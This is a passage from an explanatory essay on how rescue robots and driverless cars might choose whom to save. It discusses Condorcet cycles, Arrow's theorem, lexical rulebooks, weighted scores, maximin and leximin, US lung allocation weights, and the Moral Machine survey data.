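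Participants judged the robot more harshly than the human mainly when they thought it had made the wrong choice. In the University of Helsinki's *Robots as rescuers are not allowed to make mistakes*, Sundvall suggests that people may excuse a person's bad decision but see a robot's as a programming error.

If someone has to be harmed in an accident, it seems fairer that it should be those who caused it than someone innocent, as Kamm suggested about car crashes. But a robot that always put the innocent first would save one fisherman rather than fifty drunk people on a pleasure boat, and drunkenness is hardly a good enough reason to let fifty people drown. None of the studies set more than two culprits against an innocent person, so they do not show how many culprits people would leave to die. In a real crash, one of the two motorboaters might have been just a passenger.

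### The helmet problem

Sundvall and colleagues begin with a scene from the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot saves a detective from a sinking car and leaves a 12-year-old to drown because the child is less likely to survive. Choosing by chance of survival can punish people for being careful, even though it sounds more neutral than choosing by age or social worth.

Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, considers a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. If the collision would kill the helmeted rider with a probability of 30 per cent and the other with a probability of 60 per cent, a car that minimises expected deaths hits the rider with the helmet. Goodall notes that many people would find this unfair. The philosopher Patrick Lin, in a chapter of *Autonomes Fahren*, adds that some riders might stop wearing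 helmets so that cars would not single them out. With these figures, a helmet would no longer reduce its wearer's overall risk of death if it doubled the chance of being in a collision. Such choices are probably too rare to have that effect, so the unfairness seems a more serious problem than the incentive.

A rescue robot can disadvantage careful people in the same way. Suppose two people are trapped and the robot can save only one. One has a smoke hood that gives her an even chance of surviving without help, while the other will die unless the robot reaches him. If the robot minimises expected deaths, it leaves the woman. This seems easier to accept than hitting the helmeted rider, perhaps because the robot helps the person who needs it more and injures no one.

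Goodall also quotes figures from the traffic researcher Leonard Evans on deaths in two-vehicle collisions. A 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, a drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one, and a woman is 28 per cent more likely to die than a man of similar age. If those ratios also apply when a driverless car must choose which of two similar vehicles to hit, a car that minimises deaths will hit the younger driver, the sober driver or the man, whereas people who favour youth or innocence would want it to spare the young and the sober.

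Counting life-years reverses the choice between the two ages. Suppose the 20-year-old has 62 years left and a probability p of dying if hit, while the 70-year-old has 15 years left and is three times as likely to die. The expected loss is 62p years if the car hits the 20-year-old and 3p × 15 = 45p years if it hits the 70-year-old, so the car hits the older driver.

The designer could stop the car from using information about helmets. If the car chose between the two motorcyclists at random, it would cause an average of 0.45 deaths per crash instead of 0.3, or 15 more deaths in every hundred such crashes. Those extra deaths matter, but someone who thinks it wrong to make careful riders bear the risk could reasonably accept them.

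### What the machine could observe

Persad and colleagues see an advantage in using age as a criterion because hospitals can check it quickly from identity documents. A robot in a smoke-filled building usually can't ask for these documents. Goodall suggests that facial recognition might let a car estimate the age, sex or drunkenness of nearby drivers, though he expects many people to find this disturbing. Smoke, masks and crash helmets would make such estimates less reliable.

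How many years someone has left is harder to judge. A robot could look up the average for the person's apparent age, but it would miss a fatal illness unless it had access to medical records. Usefulness takes even longer to assess. Nancy Spaeth, whom the Seattle committee accepted at 19, had two days of psychological tests, and her mother had to see social workers and people who dealt with the family's finances.

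A robot that arrives after a fire has started will rarely know who started it, whereas the lifeguard in Sundvall's story could see the drunk motorboaters steering badly. A camera can detect a motorcyclist's helmet fairly easily, but helmet use is one of the features people most object to a car using.

Even a modest mistake about age can change whom the robot saves. If Room A holds four women of 40 with a total of 172 years left to live, and Room C holds two children with a total of 144, a robot that counts life-years should go to the women. But if it mistakes the women for 50-year-olds with 34 years left each, it will count only 136 years for them and go to the children.

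## Combining the three rules

In the original three-room case, proximity favours the woman of 40 in Room A, number favours the three people of 75 in Room B, and youth favours the two children of 10 in Room C. Many people think that all three considerations matter. A designer who agrees needs a way to combine them, and the method she chooses can change which room the robot enters, even if her view of what matters stays the same.

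### A majority of rules

One method is to treat each rule as a voter and compare the rooms in pairs.

| Comparison | Proximity | Number | Youth | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | **A** |
| B or C | B | B | C | **B** |
| C or A | A | C | C | **C** |

Room A beats Room B, Room B beats Room C, and Room C beats Room A, each time by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this among human voters in 1785. If the robot compares two rooms and then compares the winner with the third, it always chooses the room it left until last. If it starts with A and B, for example, it chooses C. Awarding points for rank produces a three-way tie, because each room comes first under one rule, second under another and last under the third.

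In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no cleverer voting procedure can remove the problem entirely. His theorem covers any procedure that turns voters' rankings of three or more options into a single ranking. In its usual form, it says that no procedure can meet these four conditions together:

- It gives a ranking without cycles, whatever rankings the voters submit.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, the final ranking does too.
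- The final order of two options depends only on how each voter orders those two.
- No voter is a dictator, meaning someone whose preference between any two options always prevails.

Arrow was thinking of people, and his conditions are not all equally compelling when the "voters" are criteria. The first two still seem right. A fire can trap any number of people of any age at any distance, so the three criteria can rank the rooms in any combination of orders. And if one room is nearer than another and holds more and younger people, no mixture of the three rules should favour the other room.

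The ban on dictators is much less compelling when applied to criteria instead of voters. A dictator wrongs voters by overriding their wishes, but criteria such as youth and nearness have no wishes to override. A designer who always puts number first may be wrong about what matters, but she isn't being unfair to the other criteria.

She also has a good reason to drop the third condition. It lets the procedure consider only which of two rooms ranks higher on each criterion, so being 15 metres closer counts the same as being 15 centimetres closer. This restriction makes some sense for human voters, because there is no agreed way to measure whether one person's preference is stronger than another's. A robot can measure metres and count people, but it lacks a common scale for comparing metres, lives and years of age.

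### Ranking the rules

In a lexical order, the robot uses a lower criterion only when options tie on all the higher ones. The first criterion is a dictator in Arrow's sense. No two of the three rooms tie on any criterion, so the first criterion alone decides the choice, and the robot goes to A if proximity comes first, to B if number does and to C if youth does.

The size of the difference has no effect either. With proximity first, the robot saves one person 5 metres away and leaves a hundred people 5.1 metres away. Number is safer to put first because the smallest possible difference in a headcount is one life, though expected deaths can differ by much less.

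An obvious repair, treating near-ties as ties, can create a cycle even with only two criteria. Suppose a machine saves the nearer group unless the distances differ by 10 metres or less, in which case it saves the larger group. One person is 5 m away, two people are 15 m away and three are 25 m away. The machine saves the two rather than the one, and the three rather than the two, because in each case the distances differ by only 10 m. But the three are 20 m farther away than the one, so it saves the one rather than the three.

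The robot could instead consider only the groups no more than 10 m farther away than the nearest one, and pick the largest of those. It would then go to the two people at 15 m. But if the person at 5 m walked out unaided, the robot would go to the three people at 25 m instead, even though nothing about either group had changed. The two would now be the nearest group, which would bring the three within the 10 m margin.

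A fixed cutoff works better. If the robot treats every distance up to 15 m as zero, each group's distance score does not depend on who else is in danger, so no cycle can arise. The robot goes to the two people at 15 m whether or not there is also a person at 5 m. The drawback is that one person at 15 m comes before a hundred people at 15.1 m.

### Rulebooks for driverless cars

Engineers at nuTonomy, a driverless car company, built a more flexible version of lexical order. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) define a rule as a function that assigns each possible outcome a number for how badly it violates the rule, with 0 meaning full compliance. An outcome here is the whole course of events, including other road users' movements. A rule against speeding might return the time a car spends above 45 km/h. A rule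 against hitting people might return the kinetic energy the car transfers to human bodies, so braking can reduce the violation even when the car can't avoid a collision.

A rulebook is a set of such rules in which some rank above others. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranking rule that x violates less. If the rules are ranked in a single line without ties, this definition gives a lexical order. It never produces a cycle, but it can leave two outcomes unranked if the designer has not said which of two rules matters more.

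Censi and colleagues describe a car that meets an obstacle in its lane. It can stay in the lane and pass too close to the obstacle, or cross the lane boundary and pass at a safe distance. If the rulebook ranks neither lane-keeping nor clearance above the other, whoever builds the car decides. The car will stay in its lane if the designer later ranks lane-keeping first, or cross the boundary if clearance comes first. The clearance rule uses a fixed threshold, so any gap wider than a set distance does not violate it.

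If the designer of a rescue robot ranked neither number, nearness nor youth above the others, her rules would leave the three rooms unranked, because each room is worse than each of the others on at least one criterion. This would accurately reflect what she has decided so far, but she would have to decide more before the rules could determine which room the robot should choose.

One of nuTonomy's tests involved an unavoidable collision. For the planning software of a Renault Zoe, the researchers simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the oncoming lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could slow by at most 3.5 metres per second every second, so it needed nearly 13 metres to stop, more than it had even if the vehicles had been stationary. When the rulebook treated all collisions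 alike, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake and made the impact gentler. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's fault as worse than those someone else had caused, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle.

The second rulebook reflects the view that innocent road users should not suffer for someone else's mistake. But because the order is lexical, the car would also accept a violent crash that was not its fault to avoid a slight bump that was its fault, unless a higher-ranked rule about injuries prevented this. Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top. They regard nearly all the other priorities as open to discussion and think that public debate and national regulation, not engineers, should settle those that concern safety and liability. Their cars used about 15 rules. They estimated that covering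 all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals, in about a dozen ranked groups.

In a rulebook, the designer can merge rules of the same rank by multiplying each by a positive weight and adding the results. If she gives number, nearness and youth the same rank and merges them, she gets a weighted score.

### Adding up scores

Metres, people and years are different units, so a designer has to convert them to a common scale before adding them. A common method gives the worst room 0 on each criterion and the best room 1, and scores the others in proportion. For example, the rooms are between 5 m and 30 m away, so Room B, at 20 m, is 10 m closer than the farthest room and scores 10/25, or 0.4, for proximity. If all three criteria have equal weight, Room A narrowly wins.

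Suppose the robot detects a fourth person, aged 75 and alone in Room D, 100 m away. Room D is no better than Room A by any of the three rules, and nobody would suggest going there first.

| | Room A | Room B | Room C | Room D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Youth | 0.54 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Proximity, without D | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | – |
| **Total, without D** | **1.54** | 1.40 | 1.50 | – |
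| Proximity, with D | 1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0 |
| **Total, with D** | 1.54 | 1.84 | **2.24** | 0 |

After Room D is discovered, the robot goes to the children instead of the woman, although nothing about either of them has changed. Room D extends the distance scale from 25 m to 95 m. Before, the 25 m between Rooms A and C was worth a full point, just enough to outweigh the children's lead of 0.96 on number and youth. Although the designer has kept the weights equal, the same 25 m is now worth only 0.26 of a point.

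Fixed scales prevent this. Suppose proximity falls from 1 at 0 m to 0 at 100 m, number rises from 0 for nobody to 1 for ten people, and youth falls from 1 for a newborn to 0 at the age of 100. The totals are then 1.65 for Room A, 1.35 for B and 1.80 for C, and adding another room doesn't change them. Arrow's theorem also doesn't apply, because the robot uses the sizes of the differences between rooms and not just the rooms' order.

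But someone has to choose where each scale ends. If the proximity score reaches 0 at 50 m instead of 100 m, the totals become 1.60, 1.15 and 1.50, and Room A again has the highest total. Halving the scale affects the choice between these rooms in the same way as doubling the weight on distance, though it looks like a technical detail. A designer could take her weights from a public survey, but the answers would mean little unless the respondents also knew the scales.

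Fixed scales still set exchange rates between number, distance and value. With the 100 m scale, one extra person is worth 10 m, so the robot will save one person 5 m away rather than two people of the same age 16 m away, even if it is certain to reach either group. Few people who say that distance matters "a bit" have agreed to that trade-off.

Another problem comes from scoring a group's youth by its average age. Suppose a woman of 90 is with the two children in Room C. The robot could save three people instead of two, but the average age rises to about 37 and the room's total falls from 1.80 to 1.63. That is just below Room A's 1.65, so the robot leaves all three to die and saves one. Scoring the room by its youngest member would avoid this result, but the designer would have to think of the case first, because the problem isn't obvious from the formula.

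### Putting the worst-off first

A rescuer could instead judge each option by how its worst-off person would fare. Like Harsanyi, the political philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own position, a condition he called the "veil of ignorance". But he thought they would guard against ending up at the bottom instead of seeking the best average, and would follow the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst-off person does best.

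In 2017 the philosopher Derek Leben turned maximin into an algorithm for driverless cars. The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each possible action, finds the lowest probability for each action, and takes the action whose lowest probability is highest. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) uses invented survival probabilities to illustrate the algorithm for a car carrying one passenger that can either brake and hit four pedestrians or swerve into a wall.

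| | Passenger | Each pedestrian | Lowest | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.99 | 0.05 | **0.05** | 3.81 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | **1.03** |

The car brakes because the pedestrians' 5 per cent chance of survival is better than the passenger's 1 per cent chance. On average, nearly three more people die than if it had swerved. If the chances were reversed, the car would swerve. The choice between one likely death and four therefore depends on a difference of four percentage points, which is probably smaller than the error in any such estimate.

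Leben's first version handled ties for the lowest value by deleting every copy of that value and comparing what was left. In the switch case, this removes all the deaths from both sides and leaves only survivors, so the algorithm chooses at random between killing one and letting five die. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) instead adopted a rule called leximin, which deletes one copy at a time. Cancelling one death on each side leaves four deaths if the trolley goes straight and none if it turns, so the algorithm turns the trolley.

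Leben changed his mind because the first version can rank two outcomes equally even when one is better for somebody and worse for nobody. For example, if three people have survival chances of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 under one action and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 under another, the first version ranks the actions equally, while leximin picks the first action. Leben concludes that numbers matter, but only between people who stand to lose equally. He also gives the algorithm no information about occupation, race or religion, which rules out ranking people by social worth.

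When rescue is certain to succeed, leximin sends the robot in the three-room case to Room B, as the number rule does, because that leaves the fewest people with no chance. But suppose smoke reduces the chance of success to 1 per cent in Room B, while it is 80 per cent in Room C and 95 per cent in Room A. The robot still goes to Room B, because that leaves three people with no chance, compared with four if it goes to Room C and five if it goes to Room A. Under leximin, the size of the others' chances would matter only if these numbers were tied. Expected deaths are 5.97, compared with 4.4 if the robot went to the children in Room C.

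The philosopher Geoff Keeling argues against Leben's algorithm using the continuity axiom from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Under this axiom, if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. So a small enough risk of the worst outcome is always worth taking for the sake of something better. Maximin rules out any such trade, no matter how small the risk or how large the gain.

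Maximin can have extreme consequences. Suppose one action gives one person a 1 per cent chance of survival and a thousand others a 99 per cent chance, while a second action gives all 1,001 people a 2 per cent chance. Maximin favours the second, although about 981 people would die on average instead of 11, to raise one person's chance of survival by one percentage point.

Keeling also questions whether Rawls's argument applies to these probabilities. Rawls was concerned with primary goods, which people want whatever else they want. Survival is a primary good, but a probability of survival is not obviously one, so the people behind Leben's veil are choosing between gambles. Someone equally likely to be any of the 1,001 people would have almost a 99 per cent chance of living under the first action and a 2 per cent chance under the second. It is hard to see why a self-interested person would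 choose the second.

Leben can reply that people behind Rawls's veil don't know even the odds of being one person or another, so they can't calculate an average chance. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, he also points out that every moral rule has counterintuitive results if followed consistently. That is true, but rules differ in how many people die as a result. Number-first rules also face serious objections, but they don't sacrifice 970 people to improve one person's chance by a hundredth.

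### Ranking patients for lungs

The United States has tried both lexical order and weighted scores in deciding which patients are offered donor lungs. When a donor's lungs become available, a computer ranks the patients who could receive them, and the first patient's hospital gets the first offer. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules.

Until November 2017, OPTN's rules put location first. *The Lung Lawsuit* (Glazier, 2018) explains that 58 regional organisations recovered organs, and each offered lungs to every matching patient in its own service area before anyone outside it. Within an area, sicker patients generally came first. The government had drawn the areas to show which hospitals each organisation worked with, not to share out organs. They ranged from 4,000 to 800,000 square miles, and some consisted of separate pieces of land.

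Miriam Holman, who was 21, was on an artificial lung in a New York hospital. Lungs could become available less than four miles away, across the river in New Jersey, and go first to New Jersey patients who were farther from the donor and much less ill. Even someone who thought the nearest patient should come first had reason to object, because the allocation rule did not measure distance.

Holman sued on 19 November, according to a letter from HRSA (2017), the federal agency that oversees OPTN. Her lawyers argued that the boundaries were arbitrary and that federal rules forbade allocation by place of residence. The judge refused to suspend the policy but ordered an emergency review. On 24 November OPTN replaced the service areas with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor (OPTN, *Modifications to the Distribution of Deceased Donor Lungs*, 2018). Glazier, who runs two of the regional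 organisations, contrasts this with a significant change to kidney allocation that took ten years.

The circle measured distance properly, but the ranking was still lexical. The computer first sorted patients into groups by features such as blood type and whether they were inside the circle, then compared medical scores only within each group. A patient just outside the circle could therefore rank below a much less urgent patient just inside it.

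In 2023 OPTN abolished the groups and gave each patient a single score out of 100. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the original weights and the ones that replaced them in May 2026.

| What earns points | Maximum in 2023 | Maximum since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency: short expected survival without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival in the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
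| Being hard to match (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15 | 14.17 |
| Joining the list before the age of 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Having donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Short distance from the donor | 10 | 15 |

The lung allocation criteria include proximity, youth and a reward for past sacrifice. The number rule is not a separate criterion, but the two survival estimates serve a similar purpose because they help direct lungs to patients who would die without a transplant but would survive with one.

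The scales are fixed, so a new patient can't change anyone else's score as Room D did. For example, HRSA's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* sets the end of the distance scale at 5,181 nautical miles, the greatest distance between any two of the hospitals involved. Two of the guide's invented patients are a 16-year-old who could expect to survive 347 of the next 365 days without a transplant and a 69-year-old who could expect to survive 200. The 16-year-old scores 67.6 and the 69-year-old 40.7, mainly because the younger patient gets 18.9 points for age and 14.1 for being extremely hard to match. A lexical order with urgency first would rank the older patient higher.

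The new system seems to have saved lives. Before OPTN adopted it, Maryam Valapour and colleagues simulated several possible sets of weights. Physician's Weekly reports that simulated waiting-list deaths were 36 to 47 per cent lower than under the circle, and lower still when distance counted for less. RT, a respiratory care magazine, reports that the most urgent 5 per cent of patients were three times less likely to die waiting than before 2017. This compares different periods, so better treatment may explain part of the difference.

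HRSA also found that more organs went to patients out of turn after 2023 because organisations bypassed the ranked list. In November 2025 OPTN's board voted to simplify allocation by raising the weight on distance from 10 to 15 points and reducing the other weights in proportion. It also replaced the distance scale, which affected some patients much more than the change in weight. Under the old formulas, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor scored about 1.25 points less for distance than one 400 nautical miles away. Under the new formula, the gap is 9 points.

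Suppose two patients differ only in urgency and distance. The nearer one is 400 nautical miles from the donor and can expect to survive 200 days of the next year without a transplant. The farther one, at 1,000 nautical miles, would rank higher under the old score if she could expect to survive fewer than about 172 days, but under the new score only if she could expect to survive fewer than about 70.

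The change took effect as an emergency measure and lapses after twelve months unless the board makes it permanent. When OPTN invited comments in 2026, several people wrote that its own lung committee had unanimously opposed the change. One transplant patient cited a warning from seventeen patient groups that early modelling had predicted more deaths among high-risk patients on the waiting list. Another commenter argued that organisations had begun to follow the list more closely before the new weights came in, so the board could have enforced the existing order instead of changing it.

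## Taking the weights from public opinion

OPTN's board voted on the weights for lung patients. A designer who doesn't trust any board, or her own judgment, could instead work out the weights from ordinary people's choices. The largest collection of such choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the MIT Media Lab opened in June 2016. It shows visitors hypothetical crashes and asks what the self-driving car should do.

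### Thirteen crashes at a time

In every crash, the brakes have failed and the car can stay on course or swerve. Each outcome kills one group of one to five characters and spares another, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. The 20 possible characters include a baby in a pushchair, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) varied nine factors. Six concern the characters: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three concern the situation: whether the car has to swerve, whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. A session has 13 crashes, two for each of the six character factors and one in which the website picks both groups at random. The situation varies at random in all 13. There are about 26 million possible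 crashes, not counting the fully random ones. People in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

The website mostly tests the character factors separately. In a crash about age, both groups are the same size and each character is paired with an older or younger counterpart, such as a boy with an elderly man. In a crash about number, one group has the same characters as the other, plus extra ones. This makes each factor easy to measure, but number and age can conflict only in the one random crash per session. The Moral Machine therefore provides relatively little evidence on choices like the one between three people of 75 in Room B and two children in Room C.

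### What a gap of 0.49 means

Awad and colleagues measured each factor by its average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For age, this is

AMCE = (share of younger groups spared) − (share of older groups spared),

averaged over everything else that varied. The result was 0.49. Each of these crashes set a younger group against an older one, so the two shares must add up to 1, which means that people spared the younger group about 75 per cent of the time. The AMCE for staying on course was only 0.06, or roughly 53 per cent against 47.

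The three largest effects favoured humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Smaller effects favoured, in descending order, people who crossed legally, people of higher status, the fit, women, pedestrians, and staying on course. People were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a single girl than a single ordinary adult, and 16 points less likely to spare a cat. They were less likely to spare a criminal than a dog, but more likely to spare a criminal than a cat.

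An AMCE shows how often people favour a group, not how much more they value it. The gap for age would be the same whether everyone spared the younger group three times out of four, or three quarters of people always did and the rest never did. An AMCE also depends on which crashes the website shows. In their supplement, Awad and colleagues say that adding crashes between two similar groups, such as men against men, would roughly halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species. If a designer used these figures as weights in a car, the weights would therefore partly reflect the design of the questionnaire.

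### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues calculated all nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. Grouping the countries with similar results produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

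The preferences for saving the young and for saving people of higher status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets and a strong preference for saving women. People in individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the larger group.

Some of these differences seem to reflect local conditions more than considered moral views. In countries with greater economic inequality, people favoured characters of higher status more strongly. If such a country based its cars' weights on its citizens' preferences, the cars would give the poor less protection because the poor were already worse off.

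Respondents' personal traits mattered less. Almost 493,000 respondents gave their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion, and none of these traits reversed the direction of any preference.

Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the data as conclusive. The respondents chose to take part, about 70 per cent were male, and most were in their twenties or thirties. Reweighting the American answers to match the census changed little apart from the preference for pedestrians, but this assumes, for example, that young women who visit the site think like young women who don't. Before a survey can set the weights on lives, someone has to decide how much each respondent's answers count, which is harder for the whole world than for one country. Giving each country an equal say would make Luxembourg as important as China, while weighting by population would let a few large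 countries dominate.

The crashes also involved no uncertainty. Everyone in the car's path was certain to die, and the car always knew who was a child and who was an executive. Awad and colleagues admit that this is technologically unrealistic and that opinions may change once real cars make such choices and people die. Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, suggest using virtual reality to engage participants more. That would probably give a better picture of how people react in a crash, but it is less clear that it would help show what a programmer should do, since she decides at a desk and not during a crash.

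### From votes to an automatic choice

Awad described the original purpose of the Moral Machine as purely descriptive, according to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022). But he and several colleagues also helped to turn the answers into a program that makes decisions. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million people. Their system works in four steps:

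1. It collects each person's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. It learns a set of weights for each person.
3. It averages everybody's weights into one set.
4. In a crash, it scores each available outcome with the average weights and picks the highest.

The system describes an outcome by 23 features, including the number of characters of each kind, the total number, and whether they are passengers. A voter's score for an outcome is the sum of these features, each multiplied by that voter's weight for it. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds a random error. The probability that a voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is then

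P(x over z) = Φ(score of x − score of z),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and if x leads by 1, it is 84 per cent. The system looks for the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the outcome with the highest average score is at least tied for first place under any voting method that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. Most familiar methods meet these conditions, so nobody has to choose among them. They also proved that the choice is stable, meaning that the car still picks the same outcome if a different one becomes impossible. Adding an option like Room D can't change the order of the others either, because an outcome's score doesn't depend on the other outcomes.

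Both guarantees apply to the averaged model, which is in effect 1.3 million copies of one average voter who sometimes makes mistakes. The three rules ranked the rooms differently, which produced a cycle. In this system, averaging removes such differences before the vote.

Averaging can also change who wins. Suppose three voters must choose between sparing a child and sparing an older person. One scores the child 3 points higher, and the other two score the older person 0.8 points higher. The child leads by about 0.47 points on average, so the car spares the child. But if each voter votes as the model predicts, the first almost always chooses the child and the other two each do so 21 per cent of the time, so the child gets about 47 per cent of the vote and loses.

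Such reversals seem to be rare. In 3,000 test cases, the averaged model agreed with a fuller vote among modelled voters 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. Because those voters were also models, the test can't show how well the models match real people. Each person had made about 14 choices on average, which is very little evidence for estimating 23 weights. When Noothigattu and colleagues simulated voters with 20 features, the learned weights gave the right winner only 74.6 per cent of the time after 30 choices each, and 88.2 per cent after 100. They cite later work that improved predictions by assuming that people's weights resemble one another.

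They also expect averaging to cancel out much of the noise from careless or ill-informed answers. It should cancel out random mistakes, but it won't remove a prejudice that most voters share.

Public opinion may be safer in a smaller role. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a system by Rachel Freedman and others for matching kidney donors with patients. It learned weights for eight types of patient from 289 online workers, but used them only to break ties between plans that gave kidneys to the largest possible number of people. Because this lexical order puts number first, the public's preferences can't reduce the number of transplants. Even as tie-breakers, the weights need care, because people who prefer a young patient to an old one 90 per cent of the time don't necessarily think the young patient's claim is nine times as strong.

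Another project used the voting method to distribute donated food in Pittsburgh. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, many of whom answered up to 100 questions. Models of the voters predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. These voters knew the work and would be affected by the results, unlike most people who spent five minutes on the Moral Machine.

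### Adding a third answer

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that age or gender should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this affected people's answers, using 2,352 participants in the United States and Britain. Some had to choose which of two groups a car should kill, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally. In the choice between men and women, 87.7 per cent of participants without that option saved the women, while 97.9 per cent of those with it chose equal treatment.

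Number was the only one of the eight factors in the study for which equal treatment was not the most common answer, so people who wanted the car to ignore personal features still wanted it to consider how many people were at risk.

In a reply that *Nature* published alongside Bigman and Gray's paper, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the first two answers mentioned killing and the third did not. It would be equally accurate to say that the third lets the car kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection in a second study, where the third answer said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Most people still chose it for gender, fitness and status, but support fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. When one group was breaking the law, 53 per cent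 now preferred to spare the law-abiding.

Awad and colleagues also let visitors set a slider for each factor after a session, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and the law-abiding remained strong. This is decent evidence that the preference for the young isn't just a product of forced choices, though each slider started at a position based on the visitor's earlier answers, which may have influenced the final setting.

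For social status, however, people tended to save executives rather than homeless people in the crashes, while their most common answer on the sliders was to treat them equally. Awad and colleagues suggest that the crashes revealed an implicit bias that people would not want a car to act on. Noothigattu's system learns from people's choices in the crashes, so it would learn that bias.

Choosing which factors to include is also a moral decision, a point that *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes about the absence of race from the Moral Machine. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the website forced people to choose between black and white pedestrians. The answers might well reveal a racial bias, but hardly anyone would conclude that cars should be programmed to follow it. Whoever leaves race out has decided that some public preferences should not count, and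 it is hard to see how they could use a survey to decide which others to exclude.

### Impartiality needs another rule

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, which means ignoring the personal characteristics of those at risk. This rules out choosing by those characteristics, but a programmer still needs a rule that picks an action when the car has to hit someone.

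They illustrate this with a car that is about to hit a mother and her child. If it stays on course, both will die. If it swerves left, it will kill only the child, and if it swerves right, only the mother. An impartial car must ignore their ages, but that leaves several possible rules.

| Rule | What the car does | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | Stays on course | 2 |
| Random choice among all three actions | Stays, swerves left or swerves right | 1.33 |
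| Save the most people | Swerves, but the rule gives no direction | 1 |
| Save the most people, then choose at random | Swerves left or right with equal probability | 1 |

All four rules are impartial, but following the first means killing somebody for no reason, and the third is incomplete. Paulo and colleagues suggest a combination like the fourth, also a lexical order, that puts number first and breaks ties by lottery.

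In a study of which rule people prefer, 102 participants were asked whom a car should hit in three pairs: a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, and a man or a woman. They saw each pair three times, each time with a different third option: inaction, random choice or alternating between the two victims.

Participants chose the impartial answer 68 per cent of the time. The figure was 76 per cent when impartiality meant inaction, 67 per cent when it meant choosing at random and 61 per cent when it meant alternating. It varied even more with the people at risk. Participants chose impartiality 90 per cent of the time when those people differed in gender and 74 per cent when they differed in status, but only 41 per cent when they differed in age, because most wanted the car to save the child.

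Inaction was popular even though the Moral Machine found hardly any preference for staying on course. These findings are compatible, because a person can care little about whether a car swerves and still welcome a rule that spares them from naming a victim. Alternation has a practical problem that participants may not have considered. A car will probably never face a second such crash, so if each car keeps its own record, the victim will always be whoever comes first on its list. A car that alternates between doctors and homeless people must also tell them apart, although an impartial car was supposed to ignore that difference.

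The results for age depend heavily on the wording:

| Impartial answer | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| "Treat equally" (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 98% | 77% |
| Ignore personal features (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 93% | 61% |
| Inaction, random choice or alternation (Paulo and colleagues) | 90% | 41% |

The samples also differed, and one had only 102 people, so the wording may not explain the whole drop. Still, the answers on gender barely change, while those on age go from a large majority for impartiality to a majority against it. A designer can be fairly confident that people don't want cars to consider gender, but could find a survey to support either policy on age. Germany's ethics commission, however, had already rejected any weighing of age in 2017.

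### Popularity and permission

John Harris, the philosopher who devised the survival lottery, denies that the surveys would settle anything even if they agreed. In *The Immoral Machine*, Harris (2019) accuses Awad and colleagues of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" and attributes to them a four-step argument that he thinks fails at every step. Researchers find out what the public prefers, then use the popularity of those preferences to persuade owners and manufacturers that the cars contain the best solutions. They presume that public agreement gives moral licence, and conclude that manufacturers may program cars to spare or condemn people outside them.

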